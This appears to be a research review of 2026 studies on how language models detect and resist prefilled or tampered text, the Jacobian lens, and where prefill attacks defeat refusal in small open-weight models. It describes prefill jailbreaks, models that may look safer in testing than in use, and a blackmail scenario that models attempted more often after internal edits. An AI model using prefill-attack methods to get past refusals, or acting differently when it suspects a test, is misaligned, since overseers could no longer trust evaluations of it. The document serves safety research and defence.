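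| Model | Effect of rewording on detection | Effect of opposing preference on detection | Effect of opposing preference on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

These odds ratios come from a version of the model without $u$, which instead adjusts the margins of error for repeated use of the same questions. Detection depended mainly on style for the Claude models, but for Gemini 3 Flash, rewording had no effect and the position the prefill took mattered more. Resistance depended mainly on preference in all eight models, and rewording had small effects in different directions.

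The link between preference and resistance is partly a result of how the researchers measured resistance. Suppose a model favours indie games and has no idea that anyone has tampered with its reply. It may still drift back towards indie games after a paragraph praising blockbusters, and it has little reason to abandon a paragraph praising indie games. A model can therefore resist without recognising the prefill at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that outputs alone make it difficult to separate recognition from a preference reasserting itself. (In July 2026, another experiment looked for signs of this conflict inside a model.)

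They also had a judge model sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it detected inserted text. For prefilled reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure, almost always the visible reasoning block, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces for a casual question. Its best detection result may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers had to insert the text. But at least one of the untampered replies they published also contains such a block, and the model flagged no untampered replies, so the block may not fully explain the result.

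When the start of an answer was prefilled, the most common reason given was that the style seemed wrong (77%), followed by claims that an AI could not honestly make (57%). In one case the inserted text stated a definite preference for chewy sweets, and Opus 4.5 pointed out that it can't taste anything. When an earlier turn was invented, half of the explanations mentioned a contradiction. So in some cases the model had already returned to its usual preference and then took the inconsistency as evidence of tampering. Resistance would then be causing detection, though one might assume the reverse. Such detection would also fail Lindsey's condition that a model's report must not depend on the model reading its own output.

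The model generated these explanations, and they may be wrong. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 also explained why it said "bread", even though it had not chosen the word. Rewording the prefills gives stronger evidence about whether style is the cause, because it changes the style directly.

The way Opus 4.5 resisted also varied with the kind of tampering. When the prefill stopped mid-sentence, about 70% of the resisting replies reversed with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". After an invented earlier turn, just over half of them gave the usual answer without comment. Across all three kinds of tampering, about a quarter of the resisting replies explicitly corrected the earlier words.

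### Longer transcripts and misleading clues

Safety evaluations usually involve much longer text than a remark about games or sweets. One kind, the misalignment-continuation evaluation, tests whether a model continues serious misconduct that researchers wrote into its earlier turns. This lets them study rare situations without waiting for the model to reach them on its own.

When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about such transcripts afterwards, in 88% of cases it said that it hadn't written the earlier messages. That is far above its rate on everyday preferences, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers had no transcripts of serious misconduct that the model had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own messages, and a model that disowned all bad behaviour could score just as high.

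They therefore collected 17,835 transcripts of harmless work and conversation. Some came from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and others from Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own SWE-bench transcripts from other models' but close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Different wordings of the question also favoured different models. If models had a general ability to recognise their own writing, it should carry over better between types of transcript and wordings of the question.

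Some of the apparent recognition came from clues that had little to do with authorship. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to label a SWE-bench transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. This tendency alone would make a model appear good at recognising its own work if its attempts succeeded more often than the others it was shown. Claude Opus 4.6 instead labelled almost every transcript as not its own, including most of its own successful ones.

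Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, introduced another clue. When it reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The tags were visible only in the raw data sent to the model, so researchers reading the conversation on screen would not have seen them. Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a reason for thinking that the messages weren't its own, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

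To remove these differences between transcripts, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations from two public datasets, either unchanged or with one assistant message replaced. The test had 2,772 items, and a model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen replaced message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance. Several models scored well above chance, and Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. The models hadn't written the original messages either, so the test shows that they can notice when a message doesn't belong in a conversation, which is easier to explain than recognising their own work.

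When the researchers just asked the models to continue these conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replaced message. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. In one case, an inserted message had Opus 4.5 boasting about committing fraud. The model stopped, said it would not have written such things, and refused to help. Wang and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, and it isn't typical. Because models usually don't mention the replacement unless asked, checking their replies for complaints will miss most of what they could report.

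### Evaluations that prefill misconduct

These results make it harder to tell why a model stops partway through a prefilled misdeed. It may object to the action, in which case it would probably also stop if it had started the action itself. Or it may stop because the earlier steps look like someone else's. In that case, the evaluation is weak evidence of what the model would do after steps of its own, and the model would look safer in testing than it is in use.

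Suppose, for illustration, that a model stops in 90 of 100 prefilled transcripts and recognises 88 of the 100 as foreign. If it stopped in all 88 of those, it stopped in only two of the 12 that it took to be its own, or about 17%. If recognition made no difference, it would have stopped in about 90% of both groups. The overall stopping rate is the same in both cases, but the model in the first case is much more dangerous. Comparing the two groups would help tell these cases apart, although the transcripts that a model fails to recognise as foreign may also differ in other ways, such as how blatant the misconduct is.

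Recognising a prefill doesn't always make a model look safer, since Opus 4.5 often followed a prefilled opening that it later disowned. Four of the eight models in the preference tests almost never detected tampering, so recognition is less likely to explain their behaviour. They could still resist the prefill, which can distort an experiment that assumes the model accepts the position in its transcript.

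Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers measure detection and resistance separately and that developers test for both before releasing a model. They also recommend making prefills more realistic. Using examples of the tested model's replies to imitate its style reduced detection, and checking the raw input would catch accidental clues like Inspect's tags. Better imitation probably won't reduce resistance much, because rewording had little effect on it.

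Telling a model that its words may have been tampered with can change the behaviour an evaluation is meant to measure, even when the transcript is genuine. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that it might not have written some of its words, its resistance to opposing prefills rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection rose by 24 to 28. In conversations with an unaltered earlier turn, it wrongly moved away from that turn 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning.

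## July 2026: an internal objection when a model is made to choose against its preference

When a model moves away from a prefill, its reply alone doesn't show whether it recognised that the words weren't its own or drifted back to its usual preference. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for signs of conflict inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by prefilling its replies with options it did not prefer (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Right after the forced choice, the word "BUT" became prominent in the model's internal activity, though the model still usually went on to argue for the forced option.

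The researchers found the word with a new method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The result's meaning depends on what this lens measures.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, straight away or later in the text. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labels, and it can return any token in the model's vocabulary.

To build the lens, the researchers take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. They work out how a tiny change there would affect the last layer, both at that position and at every later one. For a tiny change the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian for a single prompt depends heavily on what the model is doing in that prompt, so they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble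 pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t' \ge t}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where $L$ is the last layer and $t'$ is the position at which the effect appears. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that layer's matrix and then apply the model's own final step, which normalises the vector and uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give every token a score:

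$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words, and those near the top are not always words the model is about to write. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the top-ranked word in several layers was "orange".

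The logit lens, an older method, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the final step directly to the intermediate activation. That works only if the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0). In the last layer, "spider" is (0, 1) and "table" is (1, 0). The logit lens would read the middle layer's activation as "table". If the layers in between swap the two coordinates, $J_\ell$ swaps them too, and the J-lens correctly reads "spider".

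In Claude, the two lenses agree in the last few layers but differ in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues compared them on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was better at finding that step on all six sets, though only modestly better on two.

Each token has its own direction in each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Readable content first appears a little over a third of the way through the network. In the last few layers, the readings become predictions of the next token.

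The lens can only identify concepts that are one token long, and it returns them as a list with no grammar, so a reading of "BUT" doesn't show what the contrast is with. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings they could not interpret.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A word could appear in the lens without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged the activation's "spider" and "ant" components and left the rest alone. With the two J-lens directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the edit is

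$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps those two numbers. After the edit, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers use "spider" to compute the number of legs, rather than the swap changing the answer directly because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

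Another of their experiments is a better guide to the preference result. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representations. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but it influenced only some of them. So a word can be easy to read in the J-space even when the text the model is writing doesn't depend on it. A model that argues for a prefilled option is also continuing a text, so "BUT" could likewise be present without affecting what the model writes.

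### The forced choice

For the preference experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of "world states", such as better animal welfare and low food costs, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They picked pairs with no obvious or generally accepted right answer and kept those on which the model expressed a clear preference. They don't state in the paper how many pairs they used or how consistent a choice had to be, but they released their prompts with the code. By comparison, Wang and colleagues required the same choice in seven wordings.

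They then prefilled the reply so that it selected the option the model had turned down, and applied the J-lens immediately after the words "Option A" or "Option B". They compared the result with three other prefills:

- **The preferred option.** The reply selected what the model would have chosen itself.
- **Someone else's preference, stated wrongly.** For example, a campaigner on the cost of living opted for higher food costs.
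- **A false statement of fact.** For example, the reply gave the wrong capital city.

They also ran the same prefills through the base model from which Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5.

The token "BUT", in capitals, was strong in the post-trained model after the dispreferred option. It was much weaker after all three control prefills and in the base model. Other words of conflict, such as "false", "despite" and "although", were also common after the dispreferred option, but they were less specific to it because they also appeared after the factual errors and the misattributed preferences, in both models.

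The model's written replies showed almost no sign of conflict. After a prefill choosing the dispreferred option, Sonnet 4.5 argued for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say it had no preferences. It never argued for the option it had originally chosen. After the factual errors and the misattributed preferences, the model nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn, and argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time.

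The 11% are hard to classify because a model that stops after "Option A" may be declining to defend the choice, or it may be treating the two words as a complete answer. Gurnee and colleagues don't compare this rate with how often the model stops after its preferred option, a comparison that would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What "BUT" could mean

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the signal as an internal objection that the model does not voice. Their controls support part of this reading. "BUT" was weaker after the preferred option, which suggests that it is not a response to any committed answer to a question of values. The results with misattributed preferences make it unlikely that the signal marks every mismatch between a person and a choice. The signal was also absent in the base model, which is trained to predict ordinary text, and this suggests that "BUT" is not simply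 how English text usually continues after such a choice.

Surprise alone would be a simpler explanation for "BUT", but it doesn't seem to fit the results. The model would rarely have written the dispreferred option itself, so the prefill is surprising as well as unwelcome. But the factual errors should be even more surprising, and "BUT" was weaker after them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the dispreferred option a probability of 2% and a wrong capital city a probability of 0.01%. The usual measure of surprise, $-\log_2 p$, is then 5.6 bits for the option and 13.3 bits for the city, so a signal that tracked only surprise would be stronger after the wrong city.

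This rules out a single all-purpose surprise signal, but surprise could still produce different words in different settings. People answer a false statement with "false" or "wrong" and a debatable choice with "but". A model that had learned this would show the same pattern without objecting to anything. The comparison with the base model doesn't rule out this explanation either, because the researchers chose the pairs using the post-trained model's preferences. The base model may have no strong preference on those pairs, in which case the forced option would not surprise it much. A fairer comparison would use pairs on which the base model also has a clear favourite.

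Separating preference from surprise requires prefills that vary the two independently:

| | Agrees with the model's preference | Opposes the model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model finds likely | Tested (preferred option) | Not tested |
| Text the model finds unlikely | Not tested | Tested (dispreferred option) |

One of the missing tests would prefill a choice of the preferred option in wording the model would almost never use. If "BUT" appeared there too, it would be a reaction to the unlikely wording and have little to do with preference. In the other test, the user would ask the model to argue for the option it likes less. The model would then expect to open with "Option B", so a strong "BUT" would be much better evidence of an objection.

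Another explanation is that the model may be preparing to write "but" in its reply. The lens picks up words that the model is disposed to say now or later, and arguments about trade-offs often contain a "but". A model about to defend low food costs, for example, might be preparing to write that animal welfare matters, but families have to eat. Defending the preferred option should lead to the same kind of argument, so this would fully explain the result only if the model concedes more when it defends the option it likes less. That seems quite plausible, and it would be easy to check by counting the concessions in the replies. The capital letters are slight evidence against this explanation, since few arguments contain "BUT" in capitals. However, the lens often lists several forms of the same word, so the capitals may not mean much.

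Another reason for caution is that "BUT" doesn't predict correction across these conditions. It was strongest in the condition where the model hardly ever backtracked, and weaker in the two where the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Either an objection that the model suppresses or a concession that it is about to make would produce this pattern.

The experiment gives good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's internal activity changes after it is forced to choose against its preference, and that a factual mistake doesn't produce the same change. The controls aren't enough to show that this change is an objection.

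### The missing ablation

Gurnee and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed or strengthened "BUT", so nobody knows whether it affects the reply. They did use such tests elsewhere in the paper. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for these and related words, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180.

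Researchers could run a similar test on preferences by removing the "BUT" direction after the forced option, then checking whether the model still ended its turn 11% of the time and whether its arguments became more one-sided. Strengthening the direction might make the model return to its own choice. If neither edit changed anything, "BUT" would look more like the word "Spanish" during a continuation, which was detectable with the lens but had no effect on the text.

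Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he raises a mundane explanation for the blackmail result, that removing the direction for a word may simply stop the model from writing that word. If the model can't write that a scenario is fake, its later reasoning will differ, regardless of what it had recognised internally. Similarly, a model without its "BUT" direction might backtrack less because it had lost the most convenient word for backtracking. A test of this direction would have to leave the model able to write "but" and measure the position it ends up taking.

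The researchers could also ask the model, in the next message after a forced choice, whether it agreed with its answer. The reply could show whether the model can report the conflict, and removing "BUT" beforehand would show whether the report depends on it. In a different experiment, they told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a single J-lens direction while it read the question. It named the added concept in most trials, so it can sometimes report what is in its J-space.

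### Why the model kept going

Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from nearly half of the opposing prefills that Wang and colleagues wrote into its reasoning, whereas Sonnet 4.5 almost never reversed a forced choice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 too resisted opposing prefills far more than agreeing ones, so the difference between the two models is probably not the main reason for the gap.

The position of the prefill probably matters more. After a few sentences of reasoning that lean towards one option, the model can still choose the other in its answer. A prefill of "Option A" is already the answer, so a model that wants to change it has to contradict itself openly. Opus 4.5 reversed course less often when the prefill was at the start of its answer, and Wang and colleagues' figures imply that it did so in at most about 19% of those cases. Their prefills also stopped mid-sentence, partway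 through an argument the model could dispute, whereas after a bare commitment to an option it can only disagree with the choice itself.

Sonnet 4.5 can contradict the start of its own reply, because it did so after false statements. The most likely explanation is that training penalises a chat model for leaving an error in place, while a reasonable choice between two good things needs no correction and still gives the user the choice and reason they asked for. If so, the 88% reflects how little is at stake for the model in these questions, and a prefill against a more strongly held position might give a different result.

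The same experiment could be run on requests the model would refuse, where a prefill conflicts with safety training as well as a mild preference. Yang and colleagues later used the J-lens on such prefills.

### Role-play and unwanted thoughts

Gurnee and colleagues present the preference experiment as one of three pieces of evidence that post-training teaches a model to monitor its own behaviour. The other two have similar strengths and weaknesses.

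In the role-play experiment, system prompts told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, from a demon to a poet. The researchers also prefilled 12 long conversations, written by a different base model, in which the assistant gradually stopped behaving like Claude. In both settings, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, but not when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude. They never ranked highly in the base model.

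The words weren't copied from the text, since "disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations. But "fictional" also accurately describes a role-play, so the model could represent it without comparing the character with itself. The prefilled conversations are harder to explain this way because the model had no instruction to play a part. However, the assistant's messages in them were both out of character and written by another model, and the signal could be a response to either.

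The third experiment told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. In the post-trained model, words for failure also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. When told to think about the concept, neither model produced either kind of word in the lens.

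In its public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". In the paper itself, the researchers call this their most speculative interpretation and note that "damn" could be a response to the instruction instead of the failure. These explanations are hard to separate because the model almost never succeeded in suppressing the thought. With many more successes, researchers could check whether "damn" disappears when the forbidden concept does. Other wordings might produce those successes, since a concept appeared much less often when the researchers told the model it was irrelevant to the task than when they forbade the thought.

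The contrast with the base model is still informative in all three experiments, and it fits a broader pattern. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain has gone. While the post-trained model read the user's message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point, whether the dose was dangerous or normal. Sets of seven to ten prompts about bereavement, hazards and withheld answers gave similar results. Post-training seems to fill the J-space with the assistant's reactions, even while someone else is speaking. A reaction to a forced choice would extend this pattern, so interpreting the result as an objection is somewhat more plausible than it would be from the preference experiment alone.

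### Does the lens work on other models?

All the evidence about "BUT" comes from one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. They can test the lens on other models, and the results so far are mixed.

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts. They reproduced several of the main findings, some of them weakly:

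| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a word to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Unspoken steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Unspoken steps in prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Multi-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
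| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Mental arithmetic | Failed |

The result on factual questions matters for the spider example because, if swapping the final answer always works better than swapping the intermediate word, swapping the intermediate word may work only because its direction is similar to the answer's. Nanda suspected the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related in the model. He thought the two failures might come from his team's mistakes or from a weaker model.

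Nanda was nonetheless convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be good for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less good for confirming them, and to produce many false positives. By that standard, reading "BUT" as an internal objection is a hypothesis worth testing. His team did not repeat the preference experiment.

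The team did find something comparable in Qwen. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". When the team subtracted these tokens' directions while the model read a pun, it became less likely to recognise the pun. For instance, it responded to a joke about boiled eggs being hard to beat by listing the health benefits of eggs. Simply removing the directions had little effect, and the team could not rule out that subtraction, the stronger edit, was just damaging the model. Even so, there is no evidence of this kind for "BUT".

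An independent attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, failed. In versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token in nearly every layer. That result alone is weak evidence against the J-lens, because the same is true through most of Claude's network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because they built the J-lens to find intermediate steps. But in GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is closer to its purpose. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the attempt did not test for unspoken intermediate steps. The results suggest that the J-lens may not suit small models, but they provide little evidence about how well it works on Sonnet 4.5.

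### Self-monitoring and choice blindness

Anthropic also invited experts on consciousness to respond, and published their comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). According to global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all these processes can use.

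Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, say a conscious machine would need both to make information available throughout the system and to monitor itself, which includes detecting errors and judging what it knows. In their view, the base model's J-space already provides the first ability, while preliminary signs of the second appear only after post-training. They had suggested that Anthropic test for error detection, and they treat the appearance of "damn" after a failed suppression as something similar. That reading depends on the causal link that Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown.

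Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, accept that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single connected stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and share the same routes to the rest of the network. This matters for "BUT" because an objection in a connected stream would be available to whatever process writes the argument, and its absence from the text would need explaining. If the contents are only loosely connected, "BUT" could appear in the J-space without reaching that process.

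The 88% result resembles choice blindness, a well-known finding about people. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had not made. Dehaene and Naccache cite this experiment as an example of the limits of human introspection, which they suspect the J-space shares, but they don't apply it to the forced choices.

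Like the people in the choice-blindness experiment, Sonnet 4.5 gave reasons for an option it had turned down. Those people believed they were explaining their own decision, but nobody asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it thought it had chosen "Option A". It may have been defending the option as its own view, or just continuing the text as a competent writer would.

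## July 2026: where inside the model a prefill defeats refusal

Gurnee and colleagues read a signal after a forced choice but did not test whether it affected the reply. In the same month, Kwon published *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which runs this kind of test on refusal in much smaller open-weight models. Kwon concluded that these models already represent the harm when the reply starts, and that they comply mainly because language models tend to continue the text they are given.

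### Registering harm and complying anyway

The main experiments used four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: SmolLM2, Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Kwon took harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The attack began every reply with the same three-word agreeing phrase. Kwon counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Kwon also trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

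Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of the harmful requests without the prefill and 3% with it. The probe's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.975 for the harmful requests the model complied with, 0.966 for the ones it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests. In the other three models, the harmful requests they complied with scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

When the attacked models didn't refuse, they usually did comply. In a sample of 50 attacked replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 were not refusals, and Kwon judged that 45 of those contained substantive harmful content. For the other models, an automatic rule flagged such content in 69% to 95% of non-refusals.

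### Why the reading at the prompt cannot change

In these models, each layer computes the activation at position $t$ from the previous layer's activations at that position and earlier ones:

$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, h_2^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\big)$$

The starting value $h_t^0$ depends only on token $t$. The first layer's activation at $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, and so does every later layer's. If a prompt ends at token 30 and a prefill occupies tokens 31 to 34, changing the prefill cannot change the activation at token 30.

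So in any model of this kind, whatever its size, no prefill can change the harm reading at the prompt. Kwon notes this and reports no separate probe accuracy under attack because it would be the same. The model's readiness to refuse is also unchanged. It still gives a refusal a high probability at the end of the prompt, but the software never samples a word from that prediction.

In all four models, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99% of the time. This is evidence that the models register harm, which their architecture doesn't guarantee. Comparing requests that the model complied with to ones it refused adds less evidence than the two close averages suggest, because when the model complies with 97% of requests, their average score has to be close to the average for all requests.

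A weaker opening gave a more even split, with 41 refusals and 29 compliances. When Kwon took measurements as the model began its own text, a refused request scored higher on the harm direction than an accepted one 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The strength of the harm signal therefore explains only a little of why the model refuses some requests and accepts others.

Kwon also checked whether the probe was only detecting alarming words. Each row of the table covers 120 requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B without a prefill.

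| Requests | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless and ordinary (Alpaca) | 8% | 0.035 |

Alarming words did not change the score of a harmful request, but they seem to have made the model refuse many harmless ones. Kwon therefore withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim was based on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, the same as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. In Kwon's data, harmless requests that the model refused because of their vocabulary had lowered the similarity.

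### Putting the harm signal back

A prefill can't alter the prompt's activations, so it must defeat refusal at the positions of the reply. Kwon left the prefill in place and added the probe's harm direction to a middle layer at those positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B then refused 48% of 100 harmful requests. With random directions of the same size, it refused 14% on average, though individual directions ranged from 0% to 60%. The difference is 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). Adding the harm direction also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. When Kwon fitted the harm direction on separate requests, it restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for random directions, so the result doesn't depend on testing with the same requests used for fitting.

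Kwon saw a larger effect when replacing the entire activation at the start of the reply. Refusal returned to 100% when the replacement was the average from harmful requests, but also when it was the average from harmless requests, which served as the control. A replacement that large seems to disrupt the model's continuation whatever it contains.

Kwon placed the harm direction at different positions within a 22-token window (the four-token prefill and the next 18 tokens) to find out which positions matter.

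| Where the direction was added | Strength | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole window | Normal | 41% |
| Whole window | Half | 0% |
| First half | Normal | 42% |
| Second half | Double | 6% |
| Every other token | Normal | 1% |
| Every other token | Double | 48% |

Doubling the strength over only the second half of the tokens still had little effect, even though the total was the same as at normal strength over all of them, so the total doesn't explain the difference. The failure at half strength suggests that the signal also has to pass a threshold at each position.

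The "first half" in the paper's title therefore covers only the forced words and about seven of the model's own tokens. In a further test, adding the direction to the first third of the window worked about as well as adding it to the whole window. Editing only the model's own tokens restored refusal in at most 3% of cases, and editing only the forced words and the first token after them restored it in 10%. So the direction has to be present on the prefill itself and on several tokens after it.

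The prefill's content also mattered. The edit restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word agreement, but in only 6% to 12% after an opening that introduced a detailed guide.

These tests show where a repair works, but the prefill may defeat refusal at a different place in the model. The short window may also exaggerate the difference between the halves, because a refusal that starts in the second half has at most 11 tokens to appear.

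Kwon's choice to edit only the reply matters. Adding the same direction to the prompt as well raised refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 58%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 12% to 40%. According to Kwon, the wider edit makes a harmless request register as harmful.

Activity measured on forced words partly reflects the words themselves, so a simpler measurement, taken at the start of the reply, would have been misleading. Activity along the harm direction there was 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 after the agreeing phrase, as if the prefill had erased the signal. But it fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon forced an opening that introduced a fun fact. This is a concern for the measurements that Yang and colleagues later made at those positions.

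### Transplanting a refusal

The harm direction is only one line through a space with many dimensions. Kwon also tried a fuller version of the model's refusing state, by averaging its activations over the early tokens of refusals without a prefill and subtracting the average over the same tokens under attack:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{complying}}$$

Kwon computed this difference from 260 harmful requests and added it while the model replied to 100 others under a prefill attack. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74% when the edit covered the first half of the reply, and to 78% when it covered the whole reply. Editing only the first token gave a refusal rate of 13%, and adding a random vector of the same size gave 0%. In Phi-3-mini, the same edit restored refusal in 69% of cases, compared with 2% for a random vector.

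The transplant is more effective than the harm direction, but its contents are less clear. Kwon recorded the refusing state when the model was already writing a refusal, so part of the vector may promote the next words of a refusal. That can't be the full explanation, because the same vector raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. Its effect must depend on something about the request that the model can still access under attack.

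### Blocking attention to the prefill

The remaining question is how a few forced words keep influencing the text that follows. An attention head gives a weight to each token it draws on, and the weights add up to 1. Kwon reduced the weights on the prefill and let the model redistribute the rest. If $a_j$ is the original weight on a prefill token $j$, and $A$ is the total weight on the prefill, the new weight is

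$$a'_j = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,a_j}{1-\lambda A}$$

where $\lambda = 1$ blocks attention to the prefill completely. On average $A$ was only 0.082, so the model was already giving about 92% of its attention to other tokens. For comparison, Kwon blocked other prompt tokens that together received about the same amount of attention.

Blocking attention to the prefill while Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote its first nine tokens raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Refusals were 1% in the comparison condition, 4% when the prefill was blocked only later in the reply, and 3% when attention to it was halved. On harmless requests, the full early block raised refusals only from 0% to 4%. Kwon wrote down the predictions, and what would count against them, before running the experiment. Phi-3-mini gave nearly the same results.

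The block can't affect the first free word, because the model predicts that word at the last token of the prefill. The experiment therefore tests only what keeps the model complying after it has started. Even with the block, most attacked replies contained no refusal, so the prefill must also act by other routes, such as the words the model has already written.

### Ordinary continuation or suppressed safety

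Refusal could return for two reasons. The prefill might suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers when the model can no longer attend to the forced words. Or the prefill might only make a compliant continuation likely, as the start of any text affects what follows, and the chat model goes back to refusing when that influence weakens.

Base models can help separate these explanations because they have no safety training that a prefill could suppress. Kwon repeated the attention test on two base models and measured how often the generated text contained harmful instructions.

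| Model | No block | Prefill blocked early | Other tokens blocked early | Prefill blocked late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% | 68% |

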